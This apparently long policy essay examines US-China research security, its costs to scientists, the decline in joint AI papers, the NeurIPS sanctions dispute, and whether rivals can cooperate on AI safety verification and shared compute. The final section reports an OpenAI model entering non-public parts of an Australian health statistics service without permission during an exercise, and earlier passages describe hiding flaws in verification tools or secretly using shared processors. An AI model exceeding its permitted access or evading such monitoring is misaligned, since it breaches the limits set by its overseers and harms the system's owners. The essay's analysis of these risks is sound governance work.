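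Opponents of OMB's proposed grant rule, including Stand Up for Science, have used this argument for openness. The proposal drew nearly 497,000 public comments, a very large number for a rule about grants, but the total doesn't measure opposition to the limits on foreign partners. Many commenters may have objected to the power the rule would give political appointees, and campaigns often give supporters ready-made text.

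### The case for ending some collaborations

The House Select Committee on China, which Congress set up in 2023, wants American universities to end all work with many Chinese institutions. It argues that a Chinese scientist's good intentions can't protect shared work. A 2017 law, separate from the military-civil fusion strategy, obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The partner in Shanghai could sincerely promise to keep the X-ray team's code private and still have to hand it over.

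In September 2025 the committee published *Fox in the Henhouse*, which counted more than 1,400 papers, published over two years, that researchers with Pentagon support had written with Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions with ties to China's defence research and industry. Co-authors learn things that readers of the published paper may not, such as which experiments failed, which settings worked and what the group plans to try next. The usual reply, that anyone can read the paper, is therefore only a partial answer. But a joint paper shows only that people worked together, so the committee's count doesn't measure how often China's armed forces gained something they couldn't have learned from published work.

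The best public support for this position may be a British case. On 30 September 2026 the government told universities to end all arrangements with the China General Technology Research Institute. According to Associated Press' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026), MI5 said that more than 100 academics with links to Britain had worked on projects that Chinese intelligence secretly funded through the institute. Some of the work was on AI and cybersecurity, and MI5 said the aim was to improve China's "technical capacity for espionage". If MI5 is right, the main risk was the identity of the funder, which an academic could have missed even after examining every technical detail of a project. But outsiders can't easily check the claim, and ministers told universities to cut ties with one institute, not to stop working with China.

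The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, has sought a much wider ban. In 2025 he proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborated with institutions in, or linked to, foreign adversaries. The House added it to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law after universities and scientists objected.

### The case for judging each project

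European governments and funders mostly prefer to assess projects individually. The EU's recommendation is country-agnostic, and Germany's main research funder, the DFG, issued guidance in 2023 that asks applicants to weigh the risks of each collaboration instead of ruling out whole countries. They reason that the danger depends on what partners share. The X-ray team could safely test a public model on public scans with Shanghai Jiao Tong. It would need to think much harder before working with the same people to develop image recognition that runs on a processor small enough for a drone.

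British MPs similarly argued in November 2026 that a better-resourced system would let universities form lucrative links with China without compromising national security, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026) also argues for a more systemic approach, on the grounds that British universities depend on openness even though it exposes them to theft and misuse.

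Project-by-project review makes the most sense in principle, but it needs reviewers who understand both the technology and the partner and can answer before the grant deadline. It also works badly when a funder hides its involvement. Without access to intelligence, reviewers would probably have approved some of the work that MI5 describes.

### What the investigations did to American science

The best measurements of cost come from the years of the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 and ended in February 2022. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at 77 cases. Xie and colleagues report that the government openly investigated about 150 academics and charged about two dozen. The most prominent allegation was that they had failed to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications.

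One of them was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After Chen's arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later, prosecutors dropped all the charges.

NIH ran a separate campaign that reached more people. In August 2018, its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, the known investigations involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, according to Jia and colleagues. About 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists then known to have come under scrutiny had lost their jobs.

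#### Papers and citations

Jia and colleagues measured how the NIH campaign affected life scientists, most of whom had not been accused of anything. They compared 35,140 lead researchers who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. The result is correct only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the campaign.

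After 2018, researchers with Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, relative to the comparison group. At 5.9 papers a year, that is a loss of about one paper every eight years. Citations to their PubMed papers fell by about 10%, which looks much more serious.

Citations may have fallen because the work got worse or because fewer people in China were reading it. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began citing American research less after 2016. American researchers with Chinese co-authors probably had more Chinese readers to lose, so their citations might have fallen even if their work was as good as before.

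The pandemic may explain some of the decline, because China's travel restrictions were unusually strict. However, Jia and colleagues note that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese partners. Several of the 12 scientists they interviewed said they were less willing to start new projects with China and had moved to other topics, which set them back somewhat. Because such projects take years to reach publication, the full effect may be larger than the study could detect.

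#### Money

Funding fell by more than output. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied scientists in the US who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. It matched 6,926 of them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere. From 2019, the scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. Their funding from all sources was 10.8% lower, but that estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

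Many scientists responded by changing topics, and those who did lost less money. Changing topics did not help scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronic sensors, scientists who changed topics lost even more money.

Grant records can't show whether agencies were rejecting these scientists or the scientists had stopped applying. Xie and colleagues' survey suggests some had stopped. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities answered the online survey. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now wanted to avoid applying for them, and 61% of all respondents had thought about leaving the country.

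Those percentages are probably too high. Respondents were volunteers, and Xie and colleagues warn that worried people may have been more likely to take part and to exaggerate. Their reasons are still useful. Of the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability if they made a mistake on the forms. Disclosure rules can therefore discourage honest applicants as well as dishonest ones, and better training might reduce the number of honest applicants who are discouraged.

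#### People

Flynn and colleagues used public CVs to follow 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and graduates became 4% less likely to stay. Many chose other English-speaking countries instead, so American allies gained some of the talent the United States lost.

Established researchers also left or stopped publishing. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the US fell by 8–11%. Li and colleagues found that by the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese partners were still publishing, compared with 95% of the matched group. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent AI researcher who ran a computer vision centre at UCLA, left and now leads an AI institute at Peking University. Xie and colleagues found that the number of scientists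 returning to China had been rising for years before 2018 and then rose faster in most fields, so the Initiative may have accelerated the trend but didn't start it.

Many of the changes that Flynn and colleagues found began around 2016, two years before the Initiative. The declines also affected ethnically Chinese scientists with no professional ties to China, and applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a chilling effect from perceived hostility, not any particular policy. If so, repealing a rule might not bring people back, and it would be wrong to blame research security for the whole loss. These studies also cover a period of arrests and dismissals. A researcher who now has to take a one-hour course and list an unpaid post in Shanghai faces a much milder burden, and nobody has measured its effects in the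 same way.

### Joint AI papers since 2019

By most counts, research collaboration between the US and China peaked around 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025 and call the years since 2022 a period of "strategic bifurcation". The Wire China reports that joint AI work in their data peaked in 2019, and ASPI found the same peak for the 74 technologies it tracks.

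Changes from one year to the next are less clear. According to the South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, a Stanford report counted slightly fewer joint US–China AI papers in 2021 than in 2020. But ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, once found joint AI research rising slightly while the two countries' joint work in other fields was falling. Databases differ in which publications they include and what they classify as AI.

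The journalist Will Knight of *WIRED* examined recent elite research by using an AI coding tool to search the papers from the NeurIPS conference. *Scientific American* gives figures for Chinese science as a whole.

| What the source counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Joint US–China AI papers (Stanford, in the South China Morning Post) | Over 10,000 in 2020 | About 9,660 in 2021 |
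| Joint US–China papers at NeurIPS (Knight) | 134 of 4,497 in 2024, or 3.0% | 141 of 5,290 in 2025, or 2.7% |
| China's international collaborations that involve the US, 74 technologies (ASPI) | Nearly half in 2016 | Slightly more than a quarter |
| China's papers with any foreign co-author, all fields (Scientific American) | 26.6% in 2018 | About 19% in 2023 |

The small fall at NeurIPS could easily be chance. Joint work continues, at about one NeurIPS paper in 38 by Knight's figures, although people in the field may not notice it. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that, from personal observation, there were "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries.

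The share of papers with foreign co-authors can fall even when collaboration grows. China's total output almost doubled between 2018 and 2023, so the number of its papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 110,000 to nearly 150,000 even as their share fell. ASPI's measure of "collaboration intensity" can also fall when collaboration hasn't. It divides the number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' total output (the square root of the product of the two totals). If China's output doubled while American output and the number of joint papers stayed the same, intensity would fall by 29%. But ASPI's simpler count of collaborations with the US also fell after 2019, so part of the decline is real.

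#### What caused the decline

The pandemic can't be the whole explanation. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports that the drop began in 2019 and was sharper between China and the US than between China and the EU, which suggests political pressure from both sides. Security rules, visas, funding and Chinese policy all changed at about the same time, so timing alone can't separate the effect of the security rules from the others.

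In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields, and in 2020 it began refusing visas to some of them. Flynn and colleagues cite research that found no increase in student visa refusals during the period studied, so the fall in doctoral students probably came more from people not applying than from refusals. This fall reduces the number of co-authors later, because many joint papers begin with a former student who has gone home.

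According to ASPI, UKRI's funding for joint projects with China also fell, from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, and Australia's main grants body cut its funding for projects with collaborators in China from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. ASPI links both cuts to security concerns. But Britain had paid for some of this research from its aid budget, which it was also reducing, so a project that posed no security risk might still have lost its grant.

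In March 2020, China itself stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals, and its researchers have since built closer links with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran. Beijing's reported limits on travel by AI researchers would also reduce joint work. No published study appears to have determined how much each cause contributed to the decline in AI papers. Attributing all of it to American security rules overstates both their harm and their power.

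### What British academics report

Britain leaves most decisions to universities, which might discourage fewer people. The Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* examined how British academics have responded. UKRI funded the study, and its team included Andrew James, who had led the earlier interviews with European managers and officials. The team planned to use publication records to find academics who work with foreign colleagues, survey them about their awareness and concerns, and interview some of them in depth.

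The survey received answers from 450 academics, according to *Creating a research security culture* (2026), a conference session in May at which James spoke. In September, Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) reported the main finding that heightened security measures can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration, meaning that researchers give up lawful work because they fear the rules or find them unclear.

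If the 450 participants were a random sample, the margin of error on any percentage would be about five percentage points. That is good enough to establish whether a worry is common, but not to estimate how many projects the rules have stopped. The study recruited people who already worked with foreigners, so it would miss a young lecturer who considered a Chinese partner but never made contact. Some academics may also blame security checks for a partnership that would have ended anyway for lack of money.

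The finding still suggests that a country can't avoid the problem just by choosing advice over bans. Advice leaves more room for judgement, but a researcher who isn't sure what the adviser will say may decide the partnership is too much trouble.

### How NeurIPS banned more people than the law required

On 23 March 2026, the San Diego foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's authors. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. The handbook identified these organisations by linking to a broad US government database. The Wire China found dozens of Chinese organisations in it, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The policy also appeared to exclude Huawei,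 which had previously sponsored the conference.

Chinese scientists were in a strong position to object. In 2025 China had overtaken the US in papers at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott, and some Chinese scientists refused invitations to help run peer review.

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for scientists and engineers, joined the boycott. According to Reuters, CAST said it would stop funding trips to NeurIPS and would redirect the money to Chinese conferences or to foreign ones that respected Chinese academics' rights. It would also stop counting NeurIPS papers as research output in its own funding programmes.

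The foundation reversed its policy the same day. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the link covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, apologised, and corrected the link and the text. The ban now covers a narrower list, which The Wire China describes as a list for drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

The correction took four days but didn't undo the damage. CAST kept its position. A Chinese scientist who had previously helped run the reviewing told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because doing so might look "politically incorrect" at home. CAST also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how they could become more competitive. The foundation's mistake therefore gave Chinese officials an argument for a separate system of conferences, and CAST's response put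 pressure on the scientists whose rights it said it was defending.

The error was easy to make because the government's lists have very different legal effects. A reviewer who comments on a Huawei paper that is about to become public usually sends nothing that the Entity List controls. Even sanctions allow some ordinary academic work. In 2004 the Treasury told IEEE, a large engineering society, that it could peer-review and copy-edit papers from sanctioned countries without a licence.

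Institutions also have an incentive to restrict more than the rules require. Suppose a university's lawyers see a 1% chance that approving a partnership will lead to a $375,000 export penalty. Approval then has an expected cost of $3,750 to the university, while refusal does the legal office no harm, because it is the researchers who lose the partner. A cautious lawyer will refuse even if the partnership is worth far more than $3,750 to science. The same incentive may explain why UCLA described the data rules more broadly than the Justice Department had written them, and why some universities ended ties that were not on the Pentagon's list. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side."

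Governments could reduce this burden without weakening any control by publishing examples of permitted work, answering questions quickly, and promising not to punish institutions that followed their written advice.

### What the controls have stopped

There is much less evidence for the restrictions' benefits than for their costs. When the China Initiative ended, Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, reviewed its record in *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022). He found "scant evidence" that the illegal activity it uncovered had justified the expense and distress, and very little evidence that anyone had passed real trade secrets to China. Thorp speaks for scientists and was arguing for a conclusion, but the academic cases mostly support his judgement because they concerned disclosure rather than theft.

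At least one case outside universities in the same period was a clear success. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, and later asked for technical files about jet engines. GE worked with the FBI, which guided the engineer's replies until Xu travelled to Belgium to meet him. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

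In that case investigators watched the attempt as it happened, so they could show what Xu wanted and that he didn't get it. They succeeded through counterintelligence and the employer's cooperation. A training certificate or a disclosure form would have done little. But a course that teaches people to report odd invitations might help the FBI find the next case sooner.

Screening rarely produces such proof, because nobody finds out what a partner would have done if a university hadn't turned it down. Governments may know more from intelligence, but they usually keep it secret. MI5's warning about the Chinese institute is an exception. The warning may stop future projects, but it is also evidence that screening had failed, since more than 100 academics had already worked on earlier ones.

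The number of refusals is a poor measure of the harm prevented. Suppose 20 of 10,000 research partnerships would cause real harm. A good screening system might catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, or 499 harmless partnerships. Only about 3% of the refusals would then have prevented any harm. The real numbers are unknown, but whenever harmful partnerships are rare, even accurate screening will stop mostly harmless ones. The Pentagon's report of more than 80 terminations therefore gives little idea of what the country gained.

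A refusal may also just move the risk. Wonkhe's *Are we reducing research security risk, or just shifting it around?* calls this the waterbed effect. If one country imposes strict checks, a hostile actor can approach a partner in a country with weaker ones. For example, an American university might refuse to share an unpublished method with a partner in Shanghai while a collaborator in another country holds the same files under weaker rules. The university would record the refusal as a success even though it had not protected the method.

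ASPI cites the fall in joint papers as evidence that security policies are having an effect. They probably are, but others count the same fall as the policies' main harm. The drop shows that researchers changed their behaviour, but counting it as a benefit would require evidence that the lost projects were more dangerous than the ones that continued.

Some American officials also hope the restrictions will slow China's progress. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and it suggests that the US lost at least as much as China. Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in China who had relied on American science saw little or no fall in output, while ethnically Chinese researchers in the US became less productive. Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected by the NIH investigations grew more slowly in both countries, but this correlation across fields could have other causes.

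The threats are still real. In April 2024, three Chinese officials threatened employees of Sheffield Hallam University in England to demand that the university halt a research project, according to RUSI's *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*. Someone also interfered with the university's computer systems. Good security would have protected academic freedom in that case, but the staff needed a secure network and support from their managers, which checks on research partners would not have provided. The commentary warns that without a change in academic culture, research security will become a box-ticking exercise.

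The benefits of security measures are most convincing when people can observe them directly. OpenAI's email filters stopped a known attack on company addresses. A separate login for a hospital's scans can keep out someone who has stolen a programmer's password, and a tester can check that it does. These measures also disrupt collaboration less, since they protect files from outsiders without treating colleagues differently based on where they were born.

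### Who bears the burden

Much of the harm has fallen on researchers of Chinese origin, including many whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing. In Li and colleagues' study, people of Asian descent made up 56% of the scientists with Chinese partners but 64% of those who stopped publishing. Jia and colleagues also found larger losses among Asian scientists. Both studies inferred ethnicity from names, which misclassifies some people, but random errors would tend to understate the gaps.

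NIH has partly acknowledged the problem. *Pandora's Box* quotes Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH director, as recognising that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American, immigrant and Asian colleagues. NIH promised to work with universities to repair relationships with them. That may help, but scientists in Gang Chen's position won't recover the years they lost.

Young researchers have fewer ways to adapt. Li and colleagues found that senior scientists lost more funding, but only they could limit the loss by changing topics. A professor with several grants can let one Chinese project lapse, but that project might make up most of a thesis for the X-ray team's visiting student.

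Universities with small compliance offices face a different problem, because many of the costs are fixed. Times Higher Education's *Research security checks ‘cost universities £11 million a year’* reports an estimate from Arma, the British association for research managers. If about 155 institutions shared the £11 million equally, each would pay around £71,000, perhaps enough for one experienced member of staff. That would be £71 a project for a university with 1,000 international projects, but £3,550 a project for one with 20.

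Many small universities will therefore have nobody who knows the difference between the Entity List and the SDN list. One research manager told Arma that "people are walking away from projects" because their universities couldn't finish the checks in time. When people abandon a project this way, there is no record of a refusal, and the partner may have been safe. Arma and CETaS both recommended a shared national store of information about partners, which would probably help small universities most.

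## Can researchers from rival states work together safely?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what research partners would work on, whereas officials who screen international projects mostly look at who the partner is. The paper covers technical AI safety, which is research to make AI systems safer or easier to govern, and its main example is the United States and China. Existing guidance gives academics little help with the risks of a particular technology.

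"Cooperation" can mean coordination, in which people agree on a goal and pursue it separately, or collaboration, in which they do the work together. The distinction is useful for security because people who only coordinate don't need access to each other's systems.

### Four risks

Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helped make models better behaved, but it also made them much more useful. A government that hopes to lead in AI may not want to share such improvements with everyone.

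Cooperation can also help a rival more than oneself. If an American laboratory showed a Chinese one how to get the best performance out of a model during testing, the Chinese laboratory might use the technique to catch up.

Joint work may expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak, and few governments would share that with a rival.

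Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way to gain access) in shared software or by using shared processors for undeclared work.

Bucknall and colleagues consider these risks in four areas of research. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure covers computers and software tools for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

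| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Helping a rival more | Exposing secrets | A partner doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, though some mathematical methods could reveal new properties of a model | Avoidable if the partners check only what both already know | Possible; inspectors may learn about chips and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
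| Protocols | Unlikely; they mostly write down existing knowledge | Minimal | Little, if the subject is not sensitive | No direct access to systems, but states may bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible; general tools also speed up other AI research | Less likely to go unnoticed on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of processors, and backdoors |
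| Evaluations | Mostly indirect; developers may compete for high scores | Possible; testing techniques can improve a model, and a test of a dangerous ability shows how close a developer is to it | High for hacking or weapons, low for bias | Low for shared questions, higher if partners get access to models |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though it doesn't advise them to avoid the harder two. Confirming a claim about a model usually doesn't improve the model, and researchers can help write a protocol without access to each other's computer systems. Infrastructure is harder to share because processors can be used for almost any computing task.

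This ranking rests on careful argument rather than measurement. It compares risks but not benefits, so an area could rank well even if joint work there achieved very little. All 22 authors list institutions in North America or Europe, and Chinese researchers might have different concerns.

### Hidden flaws in shared tools

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs and jointly wrote software to count the computing operations. An engineer from either country could hide a flaw that made the software undercount certain jobs. The other country would then be worse off than if it had no software, because it would trust a false figure. Bucknall and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

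The history of encryption suggests that openness helps but isn't always enough. In 2006 NIST published a method for generating random numbers that the US National Security Agency had helped to develop. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the method might be able to predict its output, and so break encryption that relied on it. But the method remained a federal standard, and NIST didn't advise people to stop using it until 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks had renewed the suspicion.

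The same case weakens the favourable rating for protocols, because a technical standard can contain a backdoor just as software can. Bucknall and colleagues suggest, for example, a common standard for securing model weights, and a hidden flaw in that standard would be especially useful to a thief.

States can also openly shape standards to suit themselves. World Trade Organization rules push countries to adopt international standards. Bucknall and colleagues say this has let China justify making foreign companies follow some telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations promoted, though they regard such misuse as the exception.

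### What inspectors might learn

Inspectors who enter a data centre to count processors may also see how its owners protect it. The partners can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on how much inspectors may see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. Inspectors would monitor the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of the processors inside. Their equipment would record a hash and a time for everything that passed in or out. The operator would declare which jobs the centre had run and, if asked later, show that those jobs matched the recorded traffic. The inspectors wouldn't need to trust the processors or know how they worked, but both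 sides would have to trust the recording equipment.

Inspectors may need to rerun part of a declared job to confirm that it is genuine. Suppose the operator has divided its work into pieces, and the inspectors rerun a random 1% of them. If the operator has lied about 10 pieces, the inspectors have about a 10% chance of rerunning at least one of those, and if it has lied about 300, the chance is about 95%. Such sampling could expose a long secret training run but might easily miss a short one.

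It would also miss a second data centre that the operator never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who visit facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms. Each extra visit makes cheating harder but also gives the inspectors another chance to learn something the host wants to keep secret.

Other scientists have since backed cooperation in three of the four areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from different regions, cites the framework and lists certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as suitable for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation on evaluations harder.

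The two positions are compatible because a project's risk depends more on its specific subject than on the research area it belongs to. American and Chinese researchers could test an open-weight model for false medical advice at very little risk, even though this is an evaluation. If the same people designed a monitoring device for the newest American AI chips, they would be working on verification, but the Chinese researchers might learn a great deal about the chips.

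### A shared research cluster

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments could build an international computing cluster for safety research, much as they have shared the cost of the particle physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station.

A shared machine could make rivals more confident in each other's results. If American and Chinese researchers ran the same experiment on it, neither group would have to rely on a score from a computer it had never seen. The partners could also test verification methods on it before a treaty depended on them. And sharing the machine would make it harder for one country to make secret progress on it.

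That last advantage depends on good monitoring. If one partner secretly used 5% of a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors for a year, it would gain about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, at the speed assumed earlier of 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each processor. That is roughly what Meta needed to train its 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model in 2024. The partner would gain little by building another such model, because anyone can download Llama 3 free. But adapting an existing model for cyberattacks would take far less computing time, and the other partners might not notice it.

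A country could also tamper with the hardware before it arrived. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines what it would take to build a data centre that two rival countries trust, perhaps in a neutral country. Both rivals would need to be confident that no company in the supply chain, from chip designers to memory makers, had added a weakness. Open-source processors are easier to inspect but much slower than the best AI chips. Solving this might take years of joint work, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the rivals didn't trust the chips.

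Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for most sciences. ITER, an international fusion project whose members include the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule, according to Bucknall and colleagues. A research cluster delayed that long would open with badly outdated processors.

American policy is also moving in the opposite direction. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A shared cluster with advanced American chips and Chinese users would therefore probably need a special exception.

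The partners could avoid many of these problems by starting with a modest cluster that held only open-weight models and public data, so there would be no secrets on it to steal. Researchers couldn't use it to study the most powerful private models, but they might study those through a protected joint computation like the one in country C.

### Who could join a multilateral institute

The best-developed plan for an international AI institute would exclude rival states. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which an American government commission had recommended a year earlier. NSF would sponsor the institute, an American university would host it, and member governments would share the cost according to their means.

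Members would have to be "like-minded" countries that signed a founding agreement. The plan lists Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and five others as countries with which the United States already has suitable relationships. Researchers would disclose more than usual and undergo some background screening, depending on their role and project. The agreement should also cover security training and the use of "trusted, pre-approved infrastructure".

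The X-ray team's German and Canadian partners could probably take part, but the Shanghai partner could not. The main practical advantage is that members would settle the rules on security, data and intellectual property once, so each new project could start faster. A small hospital without an export control office would benefit most. But Zhang and colleagues leave member governments to work out the details, including how to screen a researcher who works in Canada but was born in China.

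*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of allied governments and companies that would develop the most advanced models. This partnership too would exclude China, and limits on chip sales would keep China behind. Yet it could become the main place where rivals checked whether each other's promises were kept, using cryptographic methods that prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Chinese experts would then take part as inspectors rather than colleagues, and China might reasonably question why it should help verify an arrangement meant to keep it behind.

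*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that would include China, beginning with steps such as secure communication between officials and tracking AI chips. The United States, China and other countries would later make joint safety commitments and invest in shared research infrastructure before signing a formal agreement. This order is sensible because governments could learn whether the other side keeps small promises before giving it access to anything valuable.

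In July 2026, China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. If the American and Chinese groups both grow, some countries may want to join both. Each side would then have to decide whether to trust a partner whose researchers also work with the other.

### What the Cold War precedents involved

Governments have sometimes shared sensitive technology while keeping the most dangerous parts to themselves. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree how to measure the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country took instruments to the other's test site and measured a nuclear explosion there. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how the experiment developed and tested seismic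 monitoring, which measures shock waves in the ground. The treaty came into force in 1990.

The hosts let their visitors learn the size of the explosion without showing them how the bomb worked. This would be harder with AI. A large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a training run produces no such signal, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look much like one that runs a shopping website. AI inspectors might therefore have to work much closer to the information their hosts want to protect.

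In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The United States benefited because a Soviet accident could have started a war.

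A lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, but AI safety techniques such as human feedback also make models more capable. The best AI equivalent of the early lock would be a method that a laboratory could explain in a few pages and that would not make a rival's model more capable. The laboratory could publish such a method without setting up a joint project.

INTELSAT, an organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, is a weaker precedent for cooperation between rivals. American and British engineers taught members how to build ground stations, and members shared the costs and profits. The United States kept control of the rockets, which had much in common with ballistic missiles, and the 1971 agreement restricted military use. In 1972 the American defence secretary objected even to selling China a ground station, because it could improve Chinese military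 communications.

The Soviet Union stayed out of INTELSAT and set up its own network with its allies. INTELSAT also depended on a large American lead in satellite technology. An AI version might let members use a powerful model without giving them the weights. But China can build strong models of its own, so it has less reason to accept a service that the United States controls.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

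In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the American and Chinese governments agreed to an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They had held talks in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls those a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

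Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

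ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The risk of this cooperation on evaluations would depend on what officials shared. A checklist for running a fair test would reveal little, but a set of questions about designing a virus could be dangerous no matter who had it.

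Chinese scholars have been cautiously hopeful. In May, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising. Another Fudan commentary noted that trade negotiators were now the main coordinators and predicted that they would focus on export controls and model governance. American officials, however, kept chip controls out of the incident channel they proposed in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trade negotiators meet often, which should help keep the talks going, but they aren't the obvious people to judge whether a test is safe to share.

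Each government may also want to learn more than it reveals. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value the talks for what they show about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could see that as a reason to say less.

The practical arrangements are vague too. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what a government should do after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models and set thresholds.

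A case from June 2026 shows how hard it may be to define an incident. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service without permission. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, and the damage was apparently small. If the system had belonged to the Chinese government, American officials would have had to decide quickly whether to report the intrusion, and Chinese officials might have taken it for an attack.

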